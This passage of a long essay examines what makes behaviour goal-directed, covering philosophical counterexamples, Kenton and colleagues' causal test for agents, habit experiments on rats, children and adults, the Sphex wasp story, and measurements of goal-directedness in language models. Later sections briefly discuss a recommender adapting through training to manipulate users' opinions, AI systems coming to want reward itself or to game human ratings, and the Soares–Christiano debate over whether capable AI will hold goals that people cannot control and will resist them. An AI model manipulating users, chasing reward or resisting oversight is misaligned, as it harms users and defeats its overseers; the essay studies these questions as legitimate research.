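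Douglas Ehring gives an example that is harder to dismiss, a bird of prey that always wounds its victims but never kills them. The bird's goal is to kill, but it behaves as if its goal were to wound. Lewis's answer does not work here, because the bird chases its prey, corrects its course and strikes, which is just the kind of process we expect from a goal.

### The trouble with ruling out obstacles

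A natural response is to exclude all interference. In 1976, Andrew Woodfield considered such a proviso on behalf of a theory like Braithwaite's, though he did not hold that theory. Under this proviso, behaviour has a certain goal if it would have ended in that goal without obstacles.

The proviso about obstacles is informative only if we know what an obstacle is. A list of obstacles would have to include things as different as salmon, shadows and intimidating locks, and nobody could complete it. But if an obstacle is anything that would prevent the outcome, the proviso means only that the outcome would occur unless something stopped it. In that sense a brick would end up on the moon if nothing prevented it, and the same is true of any possible outcome of any system.

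### Goal-directedness as a power

Tugby suggests that the difficulty comes from explaining things in the wrong order. He explores the possibility that goal-directedness is an irreducible power. If so, it explains why statements about what a system would do are true. The cat would chase a mouse because its behaviour is directed at catching one, and we should not be surprised if the signs of its goal are sometimes missing or misleading.

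A power is for a certain result whether or not that result ever occurs, as salt can be soluble without ever getting wet. So a cat that never catches anything can still have a goal. Supporters of powers disagree about how a power can be directed at something that never happens. Some compare it to thinking about things that do not exist, some describe a relation between properties, and others treat being directed at an end as basic. Tugby also acknowledges a problem with impossible goals. An inventor may spend years trying to build a perpetual motion machine, but it is unclear how anyone could have a power to build one.

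The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that it seems mysterious for two objects to differ only in what they might do, which is part of the appeal of explaining dispositions in other terms. Powers do not remove this mystery. In a 2025 review of Tugby's book on teleology, Bird argues on behalf of reductionists that they can accept everything Tugby says about powers and goals, then explain the powers by ordinary properties and the laws of nature. The two explanations work equally well for the actual world, but they differ on whether the same properties could behave differently under other laws.

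Bird also doubts that interference explains every failure. Suppose the numbers on a thermostat's dial have slipped, so that setting it to 20°C heats the room to 18°C. Another thermostat, with its numbers in the right place and its dial set to 18°C, does the same thing and has exactly the same powers. Yet only the second achieves its goal. If that is right, the goal must depend on something besides the thermostat's powers, probably on what its user wants.

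How much the parallel with dispositions supports Tugby depends on whether dispositions can be analyzed in terms of "if" statements, which philosophers still dispute. According to *Lewis' conditional analysis of dispositions revisited and revised*, most philosophers now think this analysis is false, but the paper tries to improve on Lewis's version. *On Two Recent Defenses of The Simple Conditional Analysis of Disposition-Ascriptions* discusses Choi's and Gundersen's defenses of the simplest version. Tugby does not claim to have shown that every such analysis must fail.

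The powers view also gives us no new way to identify a system's goal. We would still have to vary the circumstances and watch the cat to learn whether its power is for catching mice or getting cream.

### Does a graded measure escape?

The reductionist's best answer is to report T over a stated range instead of looking for a condition without exceptions. All three kinds of counterexample show that a system can have a disposition or goal without reaching the result in a particular case, or reach the result without having the disposition or goal. T is compatible with both because it measures how often the result occurs.

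Suppose the cat catches the mouse in 90% of futures without salmon and in none with it. If the owner brings salmon one time in a hundred, T falls only from 0.9 to 0.891. This fits everyday dispositions better. *Minkish dispositions* points out that they commonly might not show even when something triggers them. For example, a match is disposed to light but sometimes takes two strikes.

If the owner brings salmon every time, the cat's T in its own home is zero, but it may still be high over a range that includes homes without salmon. The owner can use the first number to judge whether to expect dead mice, and someone else can use the second to decide whether to borrow the cat. Similarly, the engineers who run a reactor need to know how likely a runaway reaction is with the boron rods in place, and how likely it would be if the rods failed.

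Varying the surroundings also shows the role of the Hater of Styrofoam. The dish usually ends up broken only in futures where the Hater is within earshot, so the tendency belongs to the dish and the Hater together. Lewis makes the same point about Willie, a weakling and a pacifist who is dangerous to annoy because he has a very big brother. The dangerous disposition belongs to the brother. Similarly, when the right-mover reaches the food nine times in ten, much of that success is due to whoever keeps putting the food in cell 15.

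A stated range also avoids the triviality of Woodfield's proviso. The claim "The falcon catches the pigeon in at least 60% of attempts in winds below 30 kilometres an hour" could be false, because failures within the range count against it. This works only if we can describe the range without mentioning success. If we excluded every future in which the falcon missed, the claim would be trivial, as it is with the proviso.

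The bird that always wounds is a more serious test. Its T toward wounding is 1 and its T toward killing is 0, however much we vary the weather, the terrain or the prey. But we can also vary the bird. Suppose we gave it stronger talons. If it struck more gently and went on wounding, that would be evidence that wounding was its goal. If it began to kill, it would have failed to compensate for the change, which is evidence that wounding was never its goal. Nagel's theory already included changes to a system's parts among the variations that matter, and the bird is a good reason to include them in the range.

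No range can distinguish Bird's two thermostats, because they would behave identically in every future. A reductionist can reply that the thermostat with the slipped dial tends to heat the room to 18°C, and that the goal it fails to meet is its user's. This seems right, but it means that T measures a system's tendency, and T alone does not determine what counts as the system's failure. The graded measure therefore avoids most of the counterexamples as a definition of a tendency, but fewer as a definition of a goal, because somebody must still decide which range reveals the goal.

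### Outcomes that no system can miss

A system can also get a high score because the outcome is too easy to reach. Legg and Hutter describe a very complicated environment that always gives the maximum reward, so even an agent that does nothing is optimal. They keep such environments because they weight each one by how complicated it is to describe, not by how hard it is to do well there. An environment like this adds the same amount to every agent's score, so it makes them all look more capable without changing their ranking.

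Most outcomes of this sort are only nearly unavoidable. One example is ending anywhere except cell 0. Over the usual 256 futures, the right-mover always does this, and the seeker does it in 15/16 of them, missing only when the food is in cell 0. The pebble, which serves as the default, also succeeds in 15/16, so the right-mover's perfect score is hardly an improvement. But if futures that start in cell 0 had nine tenths of the weight, the pebble would succeed only a tenth of the time, and the right-mover's score would be a large improvement. So the same outcome can be trivial over one range or weighting of futures and hard to achieve over another. Staying above freezing, for example, takes a person no effort in Singapore but a great deal in Antarctica.

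An outcome that covers every possibility, such as the cat ending up either with a mouse or without one, is trivial over any range of futures. Anyone can protect a claim about a system's goal from failure by widening the target until it includes whatever the system did.

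## Telling a goal from a fixed disposition

A system that reaches an outcome across a well-chosen range of futures may be pursuing that outcome, or it may have a fixed disposition, a built-in rule that happens to produce it. The rule determines how the system behaves in given circumstances, and it does not change when the behaviour stops producing the outcome. This suggests a test in which we prevent the behaviour from producing the outcome and see whether the behaviour changes.

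Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) build a formal account on this idea in *Discovering Agents*. They imagine a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock stops the water as well as any plumber could, so watching the pipe won't tell us whether anything is trying to block it. But if the pipe were wider, a plumber would fetch a bigger plug, while the rock would stay the same size. On their account, an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently.

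### A mouse on the ice

The main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares, which can step left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes where it intended with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slides the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The mouse plays many rounds and can learn from earlier ones.

An ordinary causal graph of one round has three variables. The mouse's choice D affects its position X, which affects whether it gets the cheese, U. Kenton and colleagues add a "mechanism variable" for each, marked with a tilde, which specifies how that variable depends on the ones before it. X̃ is the slipperiness of the ice, Ũ is how the cheese is placed, and D̃ is the mouse's decision rule. The graph then contains these arrows, along with one from each mechanism to its own variable:

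$$D\to X\to U,\qquad \tilde X\to\tilde D,\qquad \tilde U\to\tilde D.$$

To find the arrows between mechanisms, an experimenter changes one mechanism, holds the others fixed, gives the mouse time to adapt, and checks whether its decision rule has changed. If the mouse steps right, its chance of getting the cheese is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), which is 0.70 with the original numbers.

| Conditions | Cheese if it steps right | Cheese if it steps left | Best rule |
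|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.75, q = 0.9 | 70% | 30% | Right |
| Cheese usually on the left (q = 0.1) | 30% | 70% | Left |
| Ice usually reverses the step (p = 0.25) | 30% | 70% | Left |
| Both changes together | 70% | 30% | Right |

A mouse that is after the cheese switches direction when either change occurs alone and steps right when both occur. A mouse that always steps right gets the cheese just as often under the original conditions, but its rule never changes, so its graph has no arrows into D̃.

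The arrows can also distinguish a goal from a means to it. Suppose somebody hands out the cheese at random, regardless of where the mouse is. The mouse then has no reason to care how slippery the ice is, so its rule stops depending on X̃, which shows that it wanted a position only to get the cheese. Kenton and colleagues call an arrow out of a variable's mechanism "terminal" if it remains after the variable's effects on other variables are removed, but disappears when the mouse's own choice no longer affects anything. A variable is a goal if a terminal arrow leads out of its mechanism, and a decision if one leads into it.

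This procedure provably recovers the correct graph under five assumptions. The most demanding are that agents always choose the best available rule, and that the experimenter can change each mechanism in any way and let the agents know about the change. The result also depends on which variables the experimenter measures. If the experimenter doesn't record the cheese, the procedure labels the mouse's position as the mouse's goal.

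### When something else did the adapting

The right-mover fails this test, as it should, but so does the seeker. If we reverse the seeker's controls, it still issues the commands that would normally move it toward the food, so it moves away and ends up against a wall.

The seeker responds to where the food is and not to what its steps achieve. Suppose we disconnect the seeker's controls and then move the food from its left to its right. The seeker stops trying to step left and starts trying to step right, although neither has any effect. This case shows how the requirement about terminal arrows answers the possible objection that moving the food changes what the seeker's steps lead to, and that the seeker responds to that change.

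Kenton and colleagues accept the same conclusion for a thermostat. If somebody rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold. But if the designers had known that the heater would cool, they would have built a different thermostat. So on this account the thermostat alone is not an agent, but the thermostat together with the process that created it is. The same goes for most AI systems trained by reinforcement learning, where rewards shape a policy that is then frozen. If the world changed, the trained policy would usually behave as before, but training in the changed world would have produced a different policy.

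Kenton and colleagues regard this as an insight, since simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them. But it is a drawback for anyone who wants to know about a particular thermostat, because its designers' ability to adapt doesn't help it heat a room once it is installed. System-property theorists such as Nagel would also object to considering the designers at all. The two views are compatible if we specify whether we are describing the thermostat or the larger adaptive system that includes its designers.

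Sometimes the system that matters is the larger one that includes the training process. Earlier researchers had proposed that a content recommender should maximise the clicks predicted by a model of the user, instead of actual clicks, so that it would have no reason to manipulate the user's opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that developers commonly fit such a model to data about past users. If content began to affect people's opinions differently, the data would change, which would change the model's predictions and then the recommender's policy. The recommender would therefore adapt, through training, to how people's opinions change, and the original safety argument would fail.

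### Making the outcome worthless

Psychologists have been running a related test on rats for decades. They change how much an action's result is worth to the animal, rather than what the action leads to. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) explain in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* that this should directly affect an action only if the animal knows what the action produces and takes the result's current value into account.

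In 1981, Adams and Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for one food while a second food arrived regardless of what the rats did. Away from the lever, they then made one of the foods repulsive by following it with an injection that caused illness. Finally, they returned the rats to the lever and gave them no food. *Choice and goal-directed behavior in preschool children* (Klossek, Yu and Dickinson, 2011) reports that rats pressed significantly less if the spoiled food was the one they had been pressing for. Every rat had been made ill after one food or the other, so illness alone can't explain the difference. The rats also couldn't have learned during the test that pressing now produced something nasty, because no food arrived. They must have combined what they had learned separately about the lever and the food.

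Adams repeated the test in 1982 after different amounts of training. Rats that had earned food with 100 presses pressed less once the food was spoiled. Rats that had earned it with 500 presses went on pressing as much as rats whose food was still good. By this test, the heavily trained rats were pressing out of habit, meaning that the lever and its surroundings triggered the response whatever the food was worth. An observer who watched only the training would have said that all the rats were pressing to get food.

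Later experiments found that repetition does not always turn goal-directed actions into habits. Colwill and Rescorla found that rats with a choice of actions for different foods stayed sensitive to the foods' value despite extensive training. Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, describes one procedure that can produce a habit in about 360 rewarded presses and another in which rats still cared about the food after about 1,054. In the second procedure, pressing earned food only during a 30-second tone, and about half the tones brought no food. When every tone brought food, a habit formed. Bouton suggests that animals stop attending to what they are doing once the reward becomes predictable, and that surprising rewards or new surroundings can restore goal-directed control. Garr, Padovan-Hernandez and colleagues (2021), in *Maintained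 goal-directed control with overtraining on ratio schedules*, found that goal-directed control seemed to increase with training when food depended on the number of presses.

Klossek and colleagues tested 42 children aged three and four, who touched pictures of butterflies on a screen to play cartoon clips. One group always saw two butterflies and could choose between two cartoons, while the other saw one butterfly at a time. After each child had earned about twenty clips, the experimenters made one cartoon boring by playing its three clips five times. In a final minute with both butterflies on screen and no clips, the children who had been able to choose favoured the butterfly for the other cartoon, while the other group showed no such preference. Both groups had watched about the same number of clips from each cartoon, so experience of choosing between the cartoons seems to matter more here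 than how often a child saw them.

### The search for habits in people

Adults have been much harder to push into habits. In 2009, Tricomi and colleagues trained 31 people to press keys for two snacks, some for one day and the others for three. Each person then ate one of the snacks until it lost its appeal. The one-day group cut back on pressing for that snack and the three-day group did not, which is consistent with the experiments on rats.

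de Wit and colleagues tried five times to get such an effect, twice with Tricomi's own task, and failed every time. In one of their experiments, 74 students pressed foot pedals to avoid electric shocks to their wrists. Some practised twice with each warning signal and others 33 times. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the students so. The students with more practice were no more likely to go on pressing the pedal for that wrist.

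The most recent attempt, *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026), replaced the snacks with money and devalued one outcome by making it cost the participant money. Among 107 people, three days of training produced no more habitual behaviour than one day. Most adjusted to the new value, and those who did not were more likely to have misunderstood the instructions.

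Two teams that repeated Tricomi's experiment failed to reproduce its result. Most people in both groups kept pressing for the devalued snack, and the teams concluded that the task creates habits within a day. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues reanalysed their data and found that people were more likely to keep pressing if the snack had lost less of its appeal. Some may have wanted to take the food home, since they didn't have to eat it on the spot. If so, they were still pursuing a goal, which devaluing the snack had not removed.

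If behaviour changes before the system has encountered any bad results, that is strong evidence that the behaviour depended on the outcome. Unchanged behaviour is less conclusive, because it may be a fixed disposition, the system may have failed to detect the change in its situation, or it may have had a different goal all along.

### The wasp that would not learn

The best-known example of a fixed disposition that looks like a goal is the behaviour of a digger wasp of the genus *Sphex*. The wasp brings a paralysed cricket to its burrow, leaves it at the entrance, goes inside as if to check the burrow, then comes out and drags the cricket in. If somebody moves the cricket a few inches while the wasp is inside, the wasp brings it back to the entrance and goes in to check again. According to the engineer Dean Wooldridge, who told the story in 1963, one experimenter moved the cricket forty times,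 and the wasp repeated the routine every time. Dennett and Douglas Hofstadter made the story famous, and Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for behaviour that seems intelligent but is mechanical.

*The Sphex story* (Keijzer, 2013) traces the forty repetitions to the French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre, who published them in 1879. Fabre also described a colony of the same species whose wasps dragged the cricket straight into the burrow after two or three attempts. Wooldridge's likely source, a 1931 book by H. G. Wells, Julian Huxley and G. P. Wells, follows the story immediately with an American wasp that broke out of the loop, but Wooldridge omitted this example. Later studies, including some of species that hunt caterpillars or other prey, also gave mixed results.

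| Observers | How often the wasps repeated the visit |
|---|---|
| Fabre | Forty times in one case, but two or three times in another colony |
| George and Elizabeth Peckham | Four, four and seven times, on three different days |
| Baerends | Up to twenty times |
| Teschner | Three or four times at most in one species |
| Brockmann | 12 of 31 wasps completed all 15 trials; 10 broke out earlier |

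Of Brockmann's other nine wasps, five gave up looking for their prey and four did not finish for other reasons.

The repeated visit may also be useful. Some wasps use it to turn round inside the burrow, so that they come out head first and can seize the prey. Brockmann thought that it helped to keep prey from getting stuck in the nest. The visit can still help in either way after the cricket is moved, so the experiment is a poorer test than it seems. By the older standard of persistence, fetching the cricket back forty times looks like goal-directed behaviour, even though Fabre's most persistent wasp did not find a shorter way to deal with his interference.

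Keijzer suggests that the wasp story survives partly because it suits opposite views of the mind. Fabre used it to separate insects from beings that reason, while Wooldridge and Dennett used it to suggest that our own minds are mechanisms too. The story also suddenly changes how we see the wasp, which stops looking like an agent once the experimenter can control it completely. That reaction is poor evidence about the wasp, because a person who patiently puts a fallen book back on a shelf can also look like a machine to whoever keeps knocking it off.

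### The learner and the next level up

When half of all lines have reversed controls, there are 512 futures. The learner ends on the food in all of them, the seeker in 272, and the right-mover in only 32, the same one in sixteen as before. The seeker doesn't adapt to reversed controls, just as the right-mover doesn't adapt to moving food. The seeker's rule, "step toward the food", is therefore also a fixed disposition, though at a higher level than the right-mover's.

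The learner has a fixed disposition too, which is to reverse its rule whenever a step fails to bring it closer. We can make this disposition fail by adding lines with alternating controls, which work normally on odd-numbered steps and backwards on even-numbered ones. Suppose the learner starts at least two cells from the food. Its first step brings it closer, so it keeps its rule. The second takes it away, so it reverses the rule just as the controls return to normal, and the third step takes it away as well. Every later correction also comes one step too late. On these lines the learner succeeds only if it starts on the food or next to it, which happens in 46 of 256 futures. The seeker succeeds equally often.

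A fourth walker, which also watches for alternation, can deal with all three kinds of line if each run lasts 17 steps.

| Kind of line | Right-mover | Seeker | Learner | Alternation-watcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 16 | 256 | 256 | 256 |
| Reversed | 16 | 16 | 256 | 256 |
| Alternating | 16 | 46 | 46 | 256 |
| All 768 futures | 48 | 318 | 558 | 768 |

If a walker follows any fixed program without randomness, someone can run a copy beforehand and choose a sequence of normal and reversed controls that sends every step the wrong way. A walker with a different program might get through the same sequence easily.

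The regress also affects what it means to change a policy. If a policy covers every possible history of observations, the learner has only one policy, and it already includes the different steps the learner takes after a misfire. Kenton and colleagues divide the mouse's life into rounds and treat whatever stays the same within a round as its policy, so they can say that the policy changes from one round to another. If we counted the mouse's whole life as one round, its policy would never change. Whether a system has adapted therefore depends partly on the timescale we choose.

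### Does learning or representation end the regress?

The simplest response is to treat the distinction as one of degree, as MacDermott, Fox and colleagues do in a post from the series *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*. A person adapts to cold quickly by putting on a coat, while a species may take many generations to grow thicker fur. They propose measuring how quickly a system adapts, how much performance it loses in the process, and which changes it can cope with. This works well for the walkers. We can say that the learner adapts to reversed controls after one misfire and never adapts to alternating ones, without deciding whether it "really" has a goal. The approach also sensibly treats the thermostat as something that adapts only when its designers replace it. As with Nagel's degrees of organisation, though, somebody still has to decide which changes matter more.

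Those who think that learning makes a difference in kind, as Kosoy does, can point to where a system's information comes from. The seeker works only because its builder guessed correctly how the controls would behave, whereas the learner finds this out for itself. This difference is real, and it separates Kenton and colleagues' mouse from their thermostat. But learning isn't enough to show that a system has a goal. Adams's heavily trained rats had learned to press the lever, and their pressing became a disposition that no longer depended on the food's value. Our learner would also keep going to the food if somebody poisoned it, because it can revise how it gets there but not its tendency to go.

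The case for representation starts with the rats that did stop pressing. They pressed less before pressing had ever brought them food they found repulsive, whereas our learner has to take at least one wrong step before it corrects itself. Stored responses to stimuli can't easily explain the rats' behavior, because nothing had happened at the lever to weaken the response. The rats needed some record of what pressing produced, which they could combine with what they later learned about the food. Similarly, a walker that represents how its controls work could take the right step first time if told that they were reversed. It would succeed in all 512 futures within the original 15 steps, while the learner needs 16.

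*Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) strengthens this case with a theorem about an agent that chooses optimally under every mixture of certain changes to its environment. In almost all such environments, the agent's choices are enough to recover the whole causal graph of the variables that affect its success, along with their probabilities. The proof uses the point at which the best choice switches as one condition gradually replaces another. For example, we could mix the mouse's ordinary rounds with rounds in which somebody always puts the cheese on the left. If m is the share of ordinary rounds, the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9m, so the mouse should step right only when m is above 5/9. An observer who sees the mouse switch at 5/9 can divide one half by 5/9 to get the 0.9.

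So a system that adapts to enough different changes must contain information about causes, but a large enough lookup table could also satisfy this theorem. A representation also has no effect until some rule uses it. The rats' disposition to avoid food that had made them ill was presumably built in. If only a system with no fixed rules could end the regress, then neither representation nor anything else can end it.

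Requiring a system to represent its goal seems too strict. For any stated set of changes, we can call a disposition fixed or not by whether the system's behaviour stays the same or adjusts to reach the outcome. Representation is more useful for explaining why some systems cope with combinations of changes that neither they nor their makers have met before. A system with a separate rule for each change would also need a rule for each combination.

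### Newer proposals for tests

Several recent papers try to turn these ideas into tests that experimenters could apply to both organisms and machines. In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) argue that compensating for disturbances is too weak a criterion, because flames, hurricanes and thermostats can all keep or restore a stable state. They argue that agency begins when a system's own organisation lets it adjust how it interacts with its surroundings in anticipation of possible futures. They want anyone who makes a claim about agency to specify interventions that could support or refute it. On this view, experimenters should look for a response that comes before the harm, as the rats' response did and the learner's does not. However, López-Díaz and Gershenson offer only a provisional list of signs, and they require that a system produce and maintain itself, which would exclude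 a walker no matter how well it anticipated possible futures.

The intervention tests in *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* are meant for a continuum from simple physical systems to organisms and AI. If a walker stores the food's position, a tester might change the stored position, then disturb the walker and check whether it still heads for the new place. Passing this test wouldn't show that the walker can learn, since a seeker with such a memory could pass without learning.

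In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama base their criteria for goal-directed behaviour on how a system is organised now, not on what natural selection favoured in its ancestors. The behaviour must begin with a link to a goal, compensate for disturbances or switch strategy along the way, and end meaningfully. It can end meaningfully when the system registers success and moves on, or when it gives up for a reason that fits its other goals. Infants who have repeatedly found a toy in one place often reach there again after watching somebody hide it in another, and Barandiaran and Rama argue that this mistaken reach is still goal-directed.

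Tests of compensation leave out the requirement about endings, which matters because a system that never stops trying can look very persistent. If we disconnected the seeker's controls, it would keep trying to step toward the food until its power ran out. Five of Brockmann's wasps eventually stopped searching for prey that kept disappearing, which may have been the most sensible response.

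## Measurements on language models: wanting and ability

T is low both when a system is unable to reach an outcome and when it has the ability but doesn't use it. Suppose the seeker's battery runs out after five steps. It now reaches the food in 146 of the 256 futures, so its T toward the food falls from 1 to 0.57, even though it heads for the food as directly as before. Maximum entropy goal-directedness has a similar problem. It gives a lower score to a mouse that often turns the wrong way, whether the cause is poor eyesight or little interest in cheese.

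### Dividing by what the model could have done

To separate ability from its use in language models, *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* first measures what a model can do, and then asks how much of that ability the model uses on a task somebody gives it. If R is the score on the task, the measure is

$$\mathrm{GD}=\frac{\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{actual}}]-\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}{\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{full use}}]-\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}.$$

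The random score comes from choosing every action by chance. The full-use score is the highest average score a system with the model's abilities could get. A GD of 1 means the model used its abilities fully, and 0 means it did no better than chance. A result above 1 means the researchers underestimated the model's abilities.

In an invented example, two models are each asked to build the tallest tower they can from two of three blocks, which are 10, 8 and 6 cm tall. A random pair averages 16 cm and the best pair is 18 cm. Both models average 16.8 cm. One measures blocks well when that is its only job, and would average 17.6 cm if it measured as carefully here, so its GD is 0.8/1.6, or 0.5. The other measures badly and could not have averaged more than 16.8 cm, so its GD is 1.

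The seeker with the weak battery also has a GD of 1, because no walker with that battery could reach the food more often. The right-mover's GD depends on what we count as its abilities. If it can see the food and stop there, it could succeed in the 136 futures where the food is in its starting cell or further right. It succeeds in only 16, the same as a random walker, so its GD toward the food is 0. But if it can only walk to the wall, its full-use score equals the random score and the formula gives 0/0.

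### Building towers from blocks

Everitt and colleagues deal with this by choosing tasks that divide into parts. They test the model on each part separately, then simulate how well it would do on the whole task if it did each part as well as it did in those tests. The tasks take place in Blocksworld, a text environment where the model types commands to measure, pick up and stack blocks between 5 and 10 cm tall. Each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. The researchers tell the model in its instructions that repeating a measurement gives a better estimate.

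| Task | What the model has to do | Abilities tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Measure the blocks and build the tallest two-block tower | Estimating a height |
| Cognitive effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers, with the lower one as tall as possible | Listing, evaluating and choosing arrangements |
| Plan and execute | Do the same and then build the towers | The same three, and building a given arrangement |
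| Combined | Do the same without being told the heights | All five |

When the model has to plan and build, 20% of its actions turn into random ones, and 20% of the environment's replies include an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia.

For information gathering, the simulation takes the true block heights and adds errors drawn from the model's attempts to estimate a single height. It picks the two blocks that then seem tallest and records the true height of their tower. The average over 10,000 repetitions is the full-use score.

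Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in March and April 2025: Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, 1.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each model had 30 runs per task with three, four and five blocks. Most models did not use their abilities fully, even on problems this small. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, though they seemed to fall somewhat short on information gathering and the combined task. Those shortfalls were small enough that they could have been due to chance.

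The shortfall often came from measuring too little. Every model took fewer measurements per block when estimating heights was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run of the combined task, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once. One reading was 11.32 cm, taller than any block in the environment. The model wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but it built a poor pair of towers without taking any more. In a run of the information-gathering task, the same model measured the two leading blocks four times each and built the tallest possible tower.

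GD and success differed on the plan-and-execute task. No model did it perfectly, yet Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had very high GD because they built towers as well during the larger task as they did when building was their only task. The two GPT-4 models were nearly perfect at building in isolation but no better than the others on the larger task, so their GD was lower.

Language models often perform worse as a conversation gets longer, which could have produced the same pattern. To check, Everitt and colleagues led the Gemini models through the parts one at a time in a single conversation that was at least as long as the original task. The models generally did better this way than on the whole task, so length explains at most part of the shortfall.

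The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that GD is a fairly stable property of a model. Two simpler tests gave similar orders, with some exceptions among the Gemini models. In one, a tower collapsed when it reached a certain height, and the model could rebuild it or give up. The other counted how many measurements a model took before it submitted an estimate. That count is harder to interpret because weaker models sometimes got stuck repeating the same command, which could be a habit, like the overtrained rats' lever pressing.

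On the information-gathering task, Everitt and colleagues either told Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" or told it that its answer didn't matter, "so why bother". The encouraging prompt improved its performance a little and the discouraging one reduced it, especially with five blocks. Even with encouragement, the model did much worse than it would have if it had fully used its abilities.

The method assumes that models try harder on the small tests than on the large task. A model that made half an effort on both would seem to be using its abilities fully. The method also requires models to understand how the parts fit together, and all the models needed prompting before they reliably realised that their first arrangement might not be the best. A low GD doesn't imply that a model has no goals. Developers may have trained it to give short answers and finish quickly, which conflicts with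 measuring a block ten times.

All eight models are now old. Everitt and colleagues also tried models that reason at length before answering, but these were hard to test because they often invented the environment's replies. The scores are therefore a poor guide to current agents, though the method could still work for them.

### Looking for traces of a reward

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, made an earlier attempt that doesn't measure abilities separately. They compare two ways a policy might have been chosen, either at random from all possible policies or by picking a random reward function and then a policy that is nearly the best for it. The score is the policy's probability under the second method divided by its probability under the first. If both methods are equally likely beforehand and a classifier gives a probability p that the policy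 came from the second, the score is p/(1 − p). A policy with p = 0.8 therefore scores 4.

The test used small random worlds with ten states and four actions. The best clue to a policy's origin was how often it stayed in the same state. Policies with higher scores stayed put less often and kept more states within reach. This fits earlier work on why optimal policies tend to keep their options open, but it also shows a limitation, because the seeker stops when it reaches the food, as a system with that goal should.

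Xu and Rivera also replace the ordinary reward functions with sparse ones, which reward only a few states, because doing well on these should take more foresight. To imitate this difference in a language model, they trained copies of LLaMA-2-7B on mathematics problems. Some copies learned from only one random token (a word or part of a word) in each text, and others from every token. A classifier trained on the models' internal activity learned to tell the two groups apart. On models trained with a different set of problems, it also correctly placed those that had learned from ten tokens between the other two groups. But Xu and Rivera did not show that learning from one token makes a model pursue goals more, so the classifier may be detecting something other than goal pursuit.

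### Soares and Christiano on wanting

In all the Blocksworld tasks, the goal comes from the prompt. In 2023, Nate Soares and Paul Christiano disagreed mainly about whether a goal like that counts as something the model wants.

*Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* argues that being good at long tasks is more or less the same thing as wanting, in the behaviourist sense of causing an outcome despite obstacles. Suppose an AI has to run a year of biology experiments. Nobody could write the whole plan in advance, because it would need a branch for every possible result. The AI has to respond to each surprise and then return to the same target. If it changed targets at every obstacle, it would not finish. Soares therefore thinks it would be extremely surprising if AI became good at long tasks without also developing more of this kind of wanting.

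Christiano replied that we could ask a model, at every step, which action would best bring about X. The model would suggest ways around each obstacle, and if we connected it to something that carried out its suggestions, X would often happen. By Soares's definition, this system wants X. But if we asked about Y instead, it would work toward Y. Arguments that AI is dangerous depend on a stronger sense of wanting, in which AI has goals that people can't control or test for. Christiano thought Soares was relying on the weaker sense to establish that capable AI will want things, and on the stronger sense to conclude that it will resist us.

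Suppose each walker's run begins with an instruction that names the food's cell in half the runs and cell 15 in the other half. An obedient walker goes to whichever cell the instruction names, while the seeker ignores the instruction and goes to the food.

| Where the walker ends | Obedient walker | Seeker |
|---|---|---|
| On the food | 272 of 512 | 512 of 512 |
| In the cell named | 512 of 512 | 272 of 512 |

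If every instruction had named the food's cell, both walkers would have scored perfectly on both rows. To find out whether a goal belongs to the prompt or to the model, we have to include different prompts in the range of futures.

One of Soares's defenders answered that the obedient walker's kind of wanting is still wanting. On this view, we should first ask whether capable systems will have goals, and then separately whether people will be able to see and control them. That removes much of the disagreement, since Christiano also expects more capable systems to be more likely to want things, though for a different reason. If training rewards a system in many different situations, the system may come to want reward itself, or something that usually comes with it. This reason has no special connection to long tasks.

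Another commenter described how an AI could complete long projects without wanting their results. Suppose a person reviews each hour of its work and rates how much it seems to help a six-month project. The AI might aim only for good ratings, like an employee who leaves the long-term thinking to a manager. The AI and its reviewer together would have a strong tendency toward finishing the project, but the AI alone might not. The commenter found the agents of 2023 reassuring because people wrote their prompts and surrounding software, and could read their intermediate goals in their written reasoning. The commenter added that this reassurance would be lost if most of an agent's ability came from reinforcement learning.

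Others tried to turn the dispute into a bet. One reader gave a 70% chance that by December 2025 AI would write novels that people preferred at least half the time to a random novel from an American bookshop. If that happened, the reader gave an 85% chance that a system as "tool-like" as GPT-4 could do it. Another reader objected that the disagreement was almost entirely about what "tool-like" means, and that nobody yet knew how to measure it.

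### What longer tasks have shown since

Soares started from the observation that AI was bad at long tasks, which is much less true now. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues at the evaluation group METR introduced a way to track the change. They timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then found each AI model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. This amounts to sorting the range of futures by how long each task takes a person and finding the point where T is one half.

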